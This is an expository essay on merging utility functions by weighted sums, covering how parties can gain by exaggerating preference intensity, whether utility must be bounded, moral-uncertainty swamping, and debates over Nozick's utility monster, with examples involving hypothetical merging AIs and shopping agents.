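# Exaggerating preference intensity to gain weight when utilities are added together

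## Merging utility functions and what a party can misreport

When several parties with different goals agree to act as one, they need a rule for turning their separate preferences into joint decisions. A common proposal is a weighted-sum merger. Each party submits a utility function, a set of numbers that represents its preferences over outcomes and over gambles on those outcomes. The parties agree on a weight for each function, and from then on they act, or build an agent that acts, to maximize the weighted sum. Economists have studied weighted sums since the 1950s as a theory of what a society should want, and writers on artificial intelligence have proposed them as a way to keep peace between machines that might otherwise fight.

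But the parties report these numbers themselves, so a party that overstates how much it wants things may shift the joint decision in its favor. How well this works depends on what utility numbers mean, and they mean less than most people expect.

### What utility numbers measure

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utility numbers from choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the method with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries in between. We give the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0. To find the strawberry's utility, we offer Ann a choice between a strawberry for sure and a gamble that yields a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, the strawberry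 has utility 0.7. We can then predict Ann's other choices by comparing expected utilities. For example, she will choose the strawberry over a coin flip between a banana and a coconut, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

The construction works for any party whose preferences obey four axioms. Completeness means the party can rank any two gambles. Transitivity means its rankings never form a cycle. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses a ranking. Continuity means that if the party prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and prefers B to some other mixture of A and C.

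The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we put the coconut at 20 and the banana at 120 instead, the same indifference places the strawberry at 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90. The coin flip comes to 70, still less than the strawberry, and no other choice changes either. In general, if u represents a party's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. This transformation can change the size of the differences between utilities, but it preserves their ratios. On both scales, the difference between coconut and strawberry is 70% of the difference between coconut and banana.

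A second person, Bob, also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we write his numbers on a scale from 0 to 10. We can't tell from either person's choices whether Bob wants the banana ten times as much as Ann does. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves makes this point more technically, saying that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility has a quantitative structure for each individual separately but provides no standard for comparing one individual with another.

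*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) starts from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 remark that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's units of utility. It proposes that a good, real or constructed, can serve as a common yardstick if t more units of it always raise everybody's utility by exactly t. But more than one yardstick may fit the same preferences, and different yardsticks generally lead to different group decisions, so somebody still has to choose one. Without a convention of this kind, it is meaningless to say that one agent's preference is twice as intense as another's.

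Amartya Sen, whose side of a long dispute Greaves reconstructs, disagreed. He held that introspection gives access to levels and differences of welfare that no choice reveals. Even if Sen is right, this does little to help merging parties, because only Bob can introspect on his own welfare and the others must rely on his report.

### Why a weighted sum

The case for adding rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved. It needs three assumptions. Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms above. The group's ranking obeys them too. And the group respects unanimity (the Pareto condition): if every individual finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B, so does the group, and if someone also finds A strictly better, the group does as well. It follows that there are weights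 w₁, …, wₙ such that the group ranks gambles by the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a version of the argument that needs almost no mathematics. Ann is about to get an apple and Bob a strawberry. On their own scales, which run from a coconut at 0 to a banana at 1, the apple is worth a to Ann and the strawberry s to Bob. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Compare two coin flips:

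- Heads, both get their fruit; tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob a coconut; tails, Bob gets the strawberry and Ann a coconut.

Ann and Bob each face the same odds in both flips, so both are indifferent between them, and the group must be too. The value of giving both their fruit therefore equals the value of serving Ann alone plus the value of serving Bob alone. Serving Ann alone is worth a × w, where w is the group's value for "a banana for Ann, a coconut for Bob", and serving Bob alone is worth s × v, where v is the group's value for the reverse. Giving both their fruit is therefore worth wa + vs.

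The axioms place almost no limits on the weights w and v. In this example the weights must add up to 1, but a group can set w to 0.99 and v to 0.01 without violating the axioms. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that under a slightly weaker unanimity condition, one party may put all the weight on its own utility function.

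The weights set an exchange rate between the parties' utilities. The Pareto frontier is the edge of the set of utility pairs that two parties could jointly reach, where neither can gain unless the other loses. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that maximising a weighted sum selects the point where the frontier's slope matches the weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent gives up one unit of the first party's utility whenever doing so gains the second more than 1.5 units. If the parties kept using different rates, they would miss trades that benefit both, so they have to settle on a single sum.

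The result is fairly robust. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that a group which violates unanimity by at most ε, measured in its own utility, has a utility function within ε/2 of some weighted sum. The result is less robust when the parties disagree about facts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake cannot carry out that plan, because the colour affects neither party's utility. Critch and Russell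 proved that the weights must shift over time toward whichever party predicted the observations better. When the parties share their beliefs, the weights stay fixed, which makes the effect of exaggerated preferences easier to isolate.

Rivals may also reject the assumption that the group obeys the axioms. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses the theorem in relation to an AI that serves a whole population, and a commenter gives a counterexample. One AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 unit if at least 90% becomes staples. In a war, each would win with probability 0.3. Both would rather flip a fair coin for the universe than fight, and each would rather fight than concede. But a weighted sum never ranks a coin flip above both of the outcomes it mixes. Another commenter suggests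 that the two flip the coin first and then build whichever agent it selects. That secures the deal, but the finished agent no longer embodies the parties' joint preference for the flip.

### The value handshake

The proposal that two superintelligences should merge in this way is called the value handshake. The blogger Scott Alexander introduced it in a post about cooperation across the multiverse, published on April Fool's Day, which gave him plausible deniability according to Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*. For example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips might meet one that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. War would use up both AIs' resources, might leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, and might end with the loser destroying everything. If both can predict that the paperclip AI would win with probability 60%, they can avoid the war by rewriting themselves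 as one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This works better than a treaty that splits the territory, because the successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits best.

The meaning of a 60–40 mix depends on the units the parties use. Suppose that a kilogram of steel makes 1,000 paperclips or 2,000 thumbtacks, that both parties count single objects, and that the successor weights the counts 0.6 and 0.4. A kilogram is then worth 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 as paperclips and 0.4 × 2,000 = 800 as thumbtacks, so the thumbtack AI, the weaker party, gets all the steel. If the thumbtack AI counts boxes of a hundred instead, its preferences are the same, but a kilogram of thumbtacks is worth only 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the paperclip AI gets all the steel.

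The parties could mean something else by "60–40", such as a 60% share of the steel, or whatever each would have expected from the war. Those are agreements about outcomes. It may be possible to work backwards from an agreed outcome to weights and units that produce it, but the outcome would not have been derived from weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

Dropping the weights and adding "comparable" utilities directly doesn't help either. Choosing a scale for each function is the same task as choosing a weight for it, so Oesterheld calls this passing the buck. Nascimento notes that rescaling the individual functions leaves the set of possible weighted sums unchanged. If u₁ is multiplied by 100 and w₁ is divided by 100, the merged agent behaves exactly as before. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the same idea to the utility monster, an imagined being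 that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, by giving it a small coefficient. An inflated scale is therefore harmless if the parties set the weights after seeing the reports and correct for it, but harmful if they fix the weights first, by military strength or by a principle of equality, and then trust the reported numbers.

### How utility grows with resources

Much of what merging parties divide is a general resource, such as matter, energy or computing time. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* treats utility as a function of such a resource, measuring how good an outcome the agent could reach with a given amount. A utility function is linear if each further unit is worth as much as the last, and concave if each further unit is worth no more than the last. It is satiable if it stops rising at some finite amount of the resource, and unbounded if it has no finite upper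 limit over the outcomes or gambles under consideration. These properties can overlap; a linear function, for example, is also concave.

| Resources (r) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Upper limit as r grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none (unbounded) |
| Concave: √r | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | none (unbounded) |
| Concave: r/(1 + r) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1, never reached |
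| Satiable: the smaller of r and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, reached at r = 2 |

A party's utility can thus be unbounded even when its returns diminish sharply, as with √r. Whether utility is unbounded also depends on which outcomes are possible. If the universe holds only 16 units, √r is at most 4 and the linear function is at most 16.

The shape of a party's utility function affects its attitude to risk. If each party held a coin flip between 16 units and nothing, the linear party would exchange it for 8 units for sure. The √r party would take 4, since √4 = 2 is half of √16, and the satiable party would take 1. Shape also determines which division of a fixed stock gives the highest total utility. As a comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* observes, the best division between two concave agents is a compromise, while the best division between two convex agents, for whom each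 further unit is worth more than the last, gives everything to one of them. With 16 units and two √r parties, an even split gives a total of 5.66 and handing everything to one party gives 4. With r² in place of √r, the totals are 128 and 256. For two linear parties on the same scale, every division totals 16, but if their scales differ even slightly, the total is highest when the party with the larger scale gets the whole stock.

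The post argues that most agents will have concave utility functions, because an agent does the best available thing first and the best things run out. It leaves open whether this will hold for AI systems, since a designer who wants a learning system to keep noticing small improvements might give it a convex reward function.

### Scale, shape and direction claims

A party can misstate its utility function in three ways, and they differ in what could expose them.

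A scale claim multiplies all of a party's utilities by a constant. In Oesterheld's cake example, a player who likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla has the utility function 4s + v, where s and v are the amounts of each that the player gets. The function 400s + 100v represents the same tastes. If the other player likes both flavours equally and has the function s + v, maximising the sum with 4s + v leaves open who gets the vanilla, while maximising it with 400s + 100v gives all the cake to the strawberry lover. It is odd to call the larger version a lie, because both versions predict the same choice in every situation, so no observation of the player could show that one is true and the other false. A scale claim can be false only relative to a convention about units that the parties have already adopted.

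A shape claim changes how reported utility grows with resources, while still treating more as no worse. A party whose true function is √r might report r, and so appear to value every additional unit equally, or report the smaller of r and 2, and so appear to gain nothing beyond 2 units. Such reports are false in the ordinary sense, and the party's choices can contradict them. Someone who has seen it accept 5 sure units instead of a coin flip for 16 knows that its utility is not linear. Multiplying by a constant cannot reproduce a change of shape, and as Oesterheld notes, no bounded function is equivalent to an unbounded one. In practice, a report often combines a change of shape with a change of scale. Replacing √r with r straightens the curve and also raises the top value, at 16 units, from 4 to 16. Dividing each function by its own top value isolates the change of shape. Four units then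 give half of the maximum on the true function and a quarter on the reported one.

A direction claim misreports which outcomes or goods a party prefers. The strawberry lover might report s + 4v, or merely understate the preference as 2s + v. Even choices without risk can expose the misreport, because others will see the party trade vanilla for strawberry at a rate that its report rules out.

A simple model covers all three. Each party i has a fixed true utility function uᵢ and submits a report rᵢ, which may differ from uᵢ. A rule that everyone knows in advance turns the reports into an outcome x. Party i judges x by uᵢ, so a misreport benefits the party only if it leads to an outcome with higher uᵢ than an honest report would have.

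Suppose two parties each get utility √r from r units of a resource, and a rule divides 16 units between them to maximise the sum of their reported utilities. If both are honest, each gets 8 units. If the first party reports 2√r instead, the rule maximises 2√r + √(16 − r), which peaks at r = 12.8. The first party's reported utility rises from 2.83 to 7.16, mostly because the report is doubled, while its true utility rises from 2.83 to 3.58. Because the unit of true utility is also arbitrary, the clearest measure of the gain from lying is the extra 4.8 units of the resource, all of which come from the other party.

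## Reporting a larger scale or an unbounded utility

In the simplest merger, the parties fix equal weights in advance and add up their reported utility functions without adjusting them. A party's gain from exaggerating then depends mostly on how sharply those functions curve.

### Linear utilities

Suppose two parties with linear utility must divide 100 galaxies. The first reports a value of 1 per galaxy and the second reports 1.01. If the first party gets x galaxies, the sum is

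1 × x + 1.01 × (100 − x) = 101 − 0.01x.

Each galaxy that goes to the first party instead of the second lowers the total by 0.01, so the second party gets all 100. If the second party had reported 0.99, it would have got none, and if it had reported exactly 1, every division would have tied.

This happens because the Pareto frontier is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 101). Its slope is the same everywhere, so unless that slope matches the weights, the sum keeps rising all the way to one end. If it does match, every point on the line gives the same sum. With more than two parties whose utilities are linear, the party with the highest report still gets everything.

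The losing party may end up worse off than if it had never joined. If each party owned 50 galaxies before the merger, that party loses all of its galaxies because two numbers that nobody could check differed by one percent.

### Concave utilities

Diminishing returns soften this result. Let the stock have size 1, and let the parties report k₁√x and k₂√(1 − x), where x is the first party's share. At the best division, a sliver of the stock adds the same amount to the sum whichever party gets it:

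k₁ / (2√x) = k₂ / (2√(1 − x)), and therefore x / (1 − x) = (k₁ / k₂)².

Each party's share is proportional to the square of the intensity it claims. A party that claims three times the intensity of its rival gets nine times as much, or 90% of the stock. In the table, each party's true utility is the square root of its share, and only the first party exaggerates.

| Claimed multiple | Liar's share | Liar's true utility | Other party's true utility | True total |
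|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

The liar gets most of the benefit from the first modest exaggeration. Increasing it from 3 to 10 adds little to the liar's utility but takes away most of what the other party had left.

Exaggeration gains a party more when utility is closer to linear. If both parties have utility xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the ratio of their shares equals the ratio of their claimed scales raised to the power 1/(1 − a). At a = 0.9 the exponent is 10, and a party that overstates its scale by 10% gets 72% of the stock. As a approaches 1, the outcome approaches the all-or-nothing result. Logarithmic utility is more curved than any of these, and a party that triples its claimed scale under it gets 75% of the stock.

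A satiable party can use the same trick, but it has less to gain. If it wants only 10 galaxies, reporting a huge multiplier gives it priority for those 10 but gets it no more.

### The bidding race

Whatever multiplier one party reports, the other does better by reporting a larger one. With linear utilities, the loser can go from receiving nothing to receiving everything by reporting a multiplier slightly larger than the winner's. With square-root utilities, a party's share rises whenever it raises its multiplier. So for any pair of reports, at least one party has a reason to raise its own. If both multiply their utilities by a thousand, the division stays the same, and each still has a reason to go higher.

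A cap on the reported numbers would stop the parties from raising them indefinitely, but both would then report the cap. Two parties with square-root utilities would split the stock evenly, as they would have if nobody had asked about intensity. For two parties with linear utilities, every division would give the same total, so they would need another way to choose one.

Unlike a high bid in an auction, which costs the bidder money, exaggerating only the scale of a utility function has no downside for the liar. The reported preferences are still the true ones, so the lie doesn't distort the decisions the merged agent makes on the liar's behalf. As the multiplier grows, the merged agent's choices approach those the liar would have made alone, and the other party's utility only breaks ties. Lying about the function's shape or direction is riskier, since it can give the merged agent the wrong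 attitude to risk or make it pursue the wrong goods.

The main restraint on exaggeration is the other party's freedom to walk away. If the other party can see the reports before it commits, and could secure 30% of the stock on its own, a party with square-root utility can multiply its reported utility by about 1.5 and get 70%. If it exaggerated more, the other party would leave. With linear utilities, this freedom usually prevents a merger, because one side gets nothing and leaves. Parties that must commit before they see the reports don't have this protection.

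### Scale in matching and fair division

Researchers who design algorithms for voting and for dividing goods usually avoid this escalation by normalising utilities, for instance by requiring each agent's values for all the items to add up to one. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects reasons for normalising. One is to limit strategic reporting, since under a rule that maximises the sum of utilities, an agent who reports the highest value for every item gets every item. Another is fairness, since the sum favours the agents whose utilities are on the largest scale even when nobody is lying.

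Aziz also points out that an egalitarian rule, which maximises the smallest utility, favours the agent who scales its reported utilities down the most. If two linear parties both report 1 per galaxy, such a rule gives each of them 50. If the first instead understates its utility as 0.5 per galaxy, it gets about 67, because it needs that many for the two reported totals to be equal.

An earlier version of the matching algorithm in *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) had the same weakness. Each agent reports how much it cares about several features of the objects. The algorithm finds the single combination of features that best captures how the objects vary, scores agents and objects on it, and pairs the highest agent with the highest object, the second with the second, and so on. This pairing maximises the sum of the products of the paired scores, so it amounts to maximising a raw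 sum of utilities along one dimension. In the earlier version, an agent could change its score just by multiplying its whole report by a constant.

Aldridge gives an example with two agents in which agent 2 changes its report from (2ε, 3) to (4ε, 6), for arbitrarily small ε. The ratio between the features stays the same, so the tastes do too, but the matching flips. The Nash product, which here multiplies the agents' gains over a random assignment, falls from ε² to 0. The agents' true preferences have not changed, so the best achievable assignment is still the same. The example proves that a change of units can spoil the outcome for the group, but not that agent 2 benefits.

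The corrected algorithm divides each report by its length, so that (2ε, 3) and (4ε, 6) become the same report. This removes claims about scale, but an agent can still misreport direction, meaning the balance between features. In another of Aldridge's examples, agent 1 values two objects at 6.041 and 6.378 and receives the first if it reports honestly. If it misstates the balance between the features, it drops below agent 2 in the order and receives the object it prefers, a gain of 0.337. Aldridge also simulated ten AI shopping agents competing for ten pairs of headphones. One agent acted for a student on a budget, and a random search through 200,000 possible reports found one that raised that agent's true utility by 33.61.

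### Claiming that utility has no limit

A party can also claim that its utility has no upper limit. When the parties are dividing a known, finite stock, the lack of a limit gives that party no extra weight, because the stock caps the utility it can get. In an essay with Fin Moorhouse for *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. Even a utility function that is linear in the number of galaxies would therefore be bounded in practice.

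An agent with such a function can still accept very long odds. A linear agent that holds one galaxy for certain would trade it for any chance better than one in 20 billion of getting them all. But it would refuse worse odds, because the prize cannot grow any further.

An unbounded function matters once the merged agent faces open-ended gambles, whose possible prizes have no largest member. Suppose the first party's utility runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.999. The second party's utility is unbounded and has a weight of 0.001. The merged agent can secure the first party's best outcome, worth 0.999 in the weighted sum, or take a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize worth y to the second party, with nothing for anyone otherwise. The gamble is worth at least

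0.001 × 0.000000001 × y = y / 1,000,000,000,000.

If y is a trillion, the gamble is worth at least 1 and the merged agent takes it. Cutting the second party's weight by another factor of a thousand means the prize must be a thousand times larger, but an unbounded utility function always has a prize that large.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call an agent reckless if it would give up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite one. They use Harsanyi's theorem to show that a weighted sum of utility functions is reckless if any function with positive weight is reckless, except in unusual cases where the unbounded functions cancel. Their functions represent moral theories, but the same mathematics applies to merging parties. The functions might cancel if one party wanted as many paperclips as possible and another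 wanted as few as possible.

The other parties could lose a great deal. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is very confident, but not certain, that nobody can achieve an infinitely good outcome. It can build an excellent finite utopia or research ways to reach that outcome. On weak further assumptions, a reckless agent keeps putting nearly everything into the research until it is certain that nobody can succeed.

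A party that falsely claims an unbounded utility may lose too. Suppose its true utility is r/(1 + r), which never exceeds 1, and it reports r. The merged agent would then exchange 8 sure units for a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million units, because the expected value of the reported utility rises from 8 to 10. The party's true expected utility would fall from 0.89 to about 0.000001. A party that expects the merged agent to face such gambles would do better to exaggerate only the scale of its utility function and report the shape truthfully.

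Rescaling the reports doesn't solve the problem for open-ended gambles. Zero-one normalisation divides each function by the distance between its worst and best outcomes, and an unbounded function has no best outcome. Any ceiling the parties picked would be arbitrary, and raising it from a million units to a billion would make each unit of a linear function count for a thousandth as much.

A ceiling set by the size of the universe has a similar defect. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who normalised by the best and worst achievable futures would then have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices among options of a fixed size, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call absurd.

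A party that reports a bounded utility can also end up with everything, because a smooth concave function is almost straight over a small enough range. Suppose a party reports a utility of r/(1 + r/1,000,000) for r galaxies, which can never exceed a million. Its hundredth galaxy adds about 0.9998 as much utility as its first. If its rival reports a linear utility of 0.99 per galaxy, maximizing the sum still gives the first party all 100 galaxies.

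### Whether utility must be bounded

The parties could reject unbounded reports out of hand if no rational agent could have unbounded utility. Decision theorists disagree about whether one could.

*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises Robert Aumann's argument that utility is bounded. If it were unbounded, a patient who could have a long and happy life would give it up for a tiny chance of some sufficiently good prize and near-certain death otherwise. A second argument uses the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Every prize is finite, so the gamble ranks above every result it could produce. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that a one-half chance of playing has the same infinite expected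 value as playing for certain, so expected values cannot rank the two.

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming that a utility function exists at all. Take a fallback X₀ and a series of prizes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each so much better than the last that the agent would swap any of them for a coin flip between the next prize and the fallback. It would also swap the fallback for a coin flip between the fallback and X₁. Now consider the gamble

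½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

If we replace every outcome in the gamble with the coin flip that the agent prefers to that outcome, each part improves, so the whole gamble should improve too. But when we add up the probabilities, the new gamble is identical to the old one, so the agent prefers the gamble to itself.

Several commenters on Christiano's post blame the step from the parts to the whole, which applies a dominance principle to infinitely many outcomes at once. The standard axioms allow an agent to keep its unbounded utility and have preferences only over gambles with finitely many outcomes, or over some wider class that excludes the troublesome ones. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) notes that utility must be bounded in Leonard Savage's theory of choice because it requires preferences over every conceivable act, given an infinite series of possible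 events. The paper uses a smaller set of acts and derives expected utility without requiring a bound.

Another approach keeps the infinite gambles but values them with a different kind of number. *Evaluating the Infinite* assigns the St Petersburg gamble a precise infinite value, so that a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much. However, comparisons between some of these infinite values violate the continuity axiom, which is one of the assumptions behind Harsanyi's case for adding utilities.

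Defenders of unbounded utility also argue that bounds create problems of their own. Beckstead and Thomas consider a raffle that saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. A bounded view might imply that no number of lives saved with probability 0.099 would be better. The raffle is then changed in steps. At each step, the winning ticket saves ten times as many people, except in the same one percent of wins, when it saves one person fewer than at the step before. Every step looks like a clear improvement. But after a thousand steps, the raffle saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise, which this bounded view does not rank above the original raffle.

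Bounded views can also make a decision depend on faraway events. If enough good things have happened in distant galaxies, total value is near its ceiling and helping people here adds almost nothing. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes a similar objection to any view that rejects tiny chances of enormous value, using events in ancient Egypt as the irrelevant factor, and concludes that accepting those chances is more plausible. A commenter on Christiano's post quotes the reply that "the utility function is not up for grabs", meaning that if an agent really wants unlimited life, a theorem gives it no reason to want something else.

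Merging parties therefore have no principled ground for calling every unbounded report a lie. Limiting the merged agent to gambles with finitely many outcomes would block Christiano's contradiction, but it would not make the parties safe, because the one-in-a-billion gamble above has only two outcomes and the merged agent would still take it. So the other parties have a practical reason to insist on a ceiling even if unbounded utility is coherent.

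### Swamping under moral uncertainty

The same arithmetic applies when one person is unsure which moral theory is true. A popular proposal is to add up each theory's valuation of an option, weighted by the person's credence in the theory. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner with 40% credence in an impartial theory and 60% in one that favours family. On the impartial theory, a gift to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and a gift to relatives 10. On the family theory, they are worth 40 and 60. The gift to charity scores 424 and the gift to relatives 40, even though the lottery winner thinks the family theory is more likely to be true.

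If we divide the impartial theory's numbers by 100, which leaves its content unchanged, the relatives win by about 36 to 28. Makins calls the effect of large differences "swamping" and treats the arbitrary choice of scale as a separate problem. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proves that under this proposal a theory with very low credence can determine the choice if its valuations differ enough. In one example, a robot follows a theory to which it gives only 1% credence.

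A merging party writes its own report and can choose whatever scale it needs to outweigh the other parties' utilities, whereas in the moral case nobody picks the large numbers in order to win.

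## The utility monster, real and pretended

So far, the large numbers in the reports have been lies or choices of unit, but some party might really gain far more from resources than the others do. A raw sum would favour that party just as strongly, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether it should.

### Nozick's argument

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), during a discussion of how we may treat animals. He first describes how a utilitarian chooses a policy, using a table with a row for each policy and a column for each creature affected. Each cell holds the net pleasure or happiness that the creature would get from that policy. The utilitarian adds up each row and chooses the policy with the highest total. Every column counts once, whether it belongs to a person or an animal.

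Nozick then imagines monsters that gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than the others lose. With one monster and a thousand people, the table might look like this:

| Policy | Each of 1,000 people | Monster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the food equally | 10 | 10 | 10,010 |
| Give the monster nearly all of it | 1 | 20,000 | 21,000 |

The people lose 9,000 between them and the monster gains 19,990, so the second policy has the higher total. The same reasoning applies to whatever the people have left, until everything has gone into "the monster's maw". Nozick calls this result unacceptable. Nobody in the example has lied or added wrongly, so a utilitarian who agrees with him must either give up the procedure or explain why the case doesn't count against it.

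Nozick's own objection applies whatever the size of the utilities. A person who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person suffers and benefits. But a society has no single life in which gains can make up for losses. If we starve a thousand people for the monster's sake, we harm them and benefit it, and talk of an overall social good hides this. Nozick concludes that morality includes side constraints, which are limits on what we may do to a person however much others would gain.

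Unlike the monster's victims, the parties to a merger agree to the arrangement. But Nozick also holds that we use people as means if we hide a purpose that would have made them refuse a deal, even if they gain enough to accept it without knowing that purpose. A party that joins a merger without knowing that its partner has inflated its report is in that position.

### Whether such a being is possible

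Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls the monster "a deep impossibility". If it took everything above starvation rations from billions of people, a small fraction of its resources could relieve an immense amount of misery. Total utility could still be higher only if the monster's life were millions of times more worth living than that of anyone we know. Parfit asks us to imagine a life a million times better than that of the luckiest person we know. The gap would resemble the one between our lives and those of barely conscious creatures such as oysters, and he thinks we can't imagine such a life.

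In that book, he still allows that an impossible case can partly test a principle. But Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, says that we cannot test a moral principle on a case we cannot even imagine, so the monster is not a good objection. He replaces it with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living and contain nothing good except "muzak and potatoes". This population is a utility monster because its total happiness can exceed that of a smaller population of flourishing people. We can imagine this case because we can imagine one life that is barely worth living, and then a great many of them.

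Diminishing returns give another reason to doubt that a single monster could take everything. Suppose each person gets utility √x from x units of resources and the monster gets k√x. As with inflated reports, the sum is highest when the monster has k² times as much as each person. If k is 100, the monster gets as much as 10,000 people do, which would leave very little for the others in a village but would hardly affect a world of eight billion people. To get half the world's resources, the monster would need a k of about 89,000, and would then have eight billion times the utility of each ordinary person.

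This makes a lone monster unlikely, but it doesn't answer the objection to the principle. *The Equality Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that goods such as money have diminishing returns but wellbeing itself does not, because each unit of wellbeing is by definition worth as much as any other to whoever gets it. Nozick's table lists wellbeing, so its entries already account for diminishing returns.

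The calculation also shows a gap in Parfit's argument, because a utility monster doesn't need unimaginable bliss. The division depends on how much each party gains from extra resources, not on how well off it ends up. If we subtract a huge constant from the monster's utility, it gets exactly the same share, even though it may now be the most miserable creature in the world.

### A monster that suffers

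Chappell (2021) builds a case of this kind in *Negative Utility Monsters*. He wants to separate the apparent absurdity of letting one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's, which is one part of Nozick's objection, from general worries about rights and about how much morality can demand.

Chappell first considers giving the monster another century of excellent life for each sacrifice, but he doubts that this would add enough value. It seems irrational to give up fifty guaranteed good years for an even chance of a hundred or instant death, so a hundred good years are apparently not worth twice as much as fifty. Perhaps a normal lifespan is long enough to complete the projects that matter most, and extra years are a minor bonus.

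Suffering seems different, because its total badness has no plausible upper limit. Chappell therefore imagines an immortal monster that has always been in agony. We must distribute a large pile of unowned resources, and anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. A utilitarian would give the monster the whole pile, and Chappell thinks this is very plausibly right.

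He then considers a harder case, in which the resources belong to people who will die without them and humanity has only a few years left anyway. He grants that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious here but still defends it. He suggests that we may be favouring ourselves only because we happened to hold the resources first.

If Chappell is right about the unowned pile, one individual's interests can sometimes outweigh everyone else's, and we should accept the claims of at least some real monsters. Parfit similarly suggested that our belief in our right to equality with a happy, god-like monster might begin to waver in its presence. The forum post *Humans are utility monsters* gofurther and says that most people everywhere have always respected utility monsters, with humans in the monster's role. But this is weak evidence about what we ought to do, since humans benefit from the arrangement.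 Nozick drew the opposite lesson from the same comparison. He thought that if people always gained more from sacrificing an animal than the animal lost, adding up the utilities would make animals too subordinate to us.

Chappell's case doesn't answer Nozick's point about separate lives, and he doesn't intend it to. Someone who accepts side constraints can give the monster the unowned pile and still refuse to take anything that other people already own.

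### Equality and priority

Another reply changes the rule so that something besides total utility counts. The simplest version treats equality as a second good and trades it against total utility at a fixed rate. The forum post *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* notes that this only means the monster must be stronger to prevail, because a strong enough monster produces more utility than any amount of equality is worth. The post suggests that equality and total utility should each have diminishing returns relative to the other.

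Prioritarians give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. Chappell suspects this explains most of our reaction to Nozick's monster, which is already well off, and why we react differently to a monster in agony. We can build this priority into the sum by taking the square root of each party's wellbeing before adding. At the extreme, we could care only about whoever is worst off. The results below are for a monster with k = 100 in the square-root model.

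| Rule | Monster's resources, as a multiple of each person's |
|---|---|
| Add wellbeing | 10,000 |
| Add square roots of wellbeing | about 22 |
| Raise the worst off as far as possible | 1/10,000 |

Even moderate priority for the worse off greatly shrinks the monster's share, and extreme priority penalises it for being easy to please. But these rules require more information than a plain sum, because they compare how well off the parties are, not only how much they gain. They also reward parties for understating their wellbeing, as Aziz noted of egalitarian rules.

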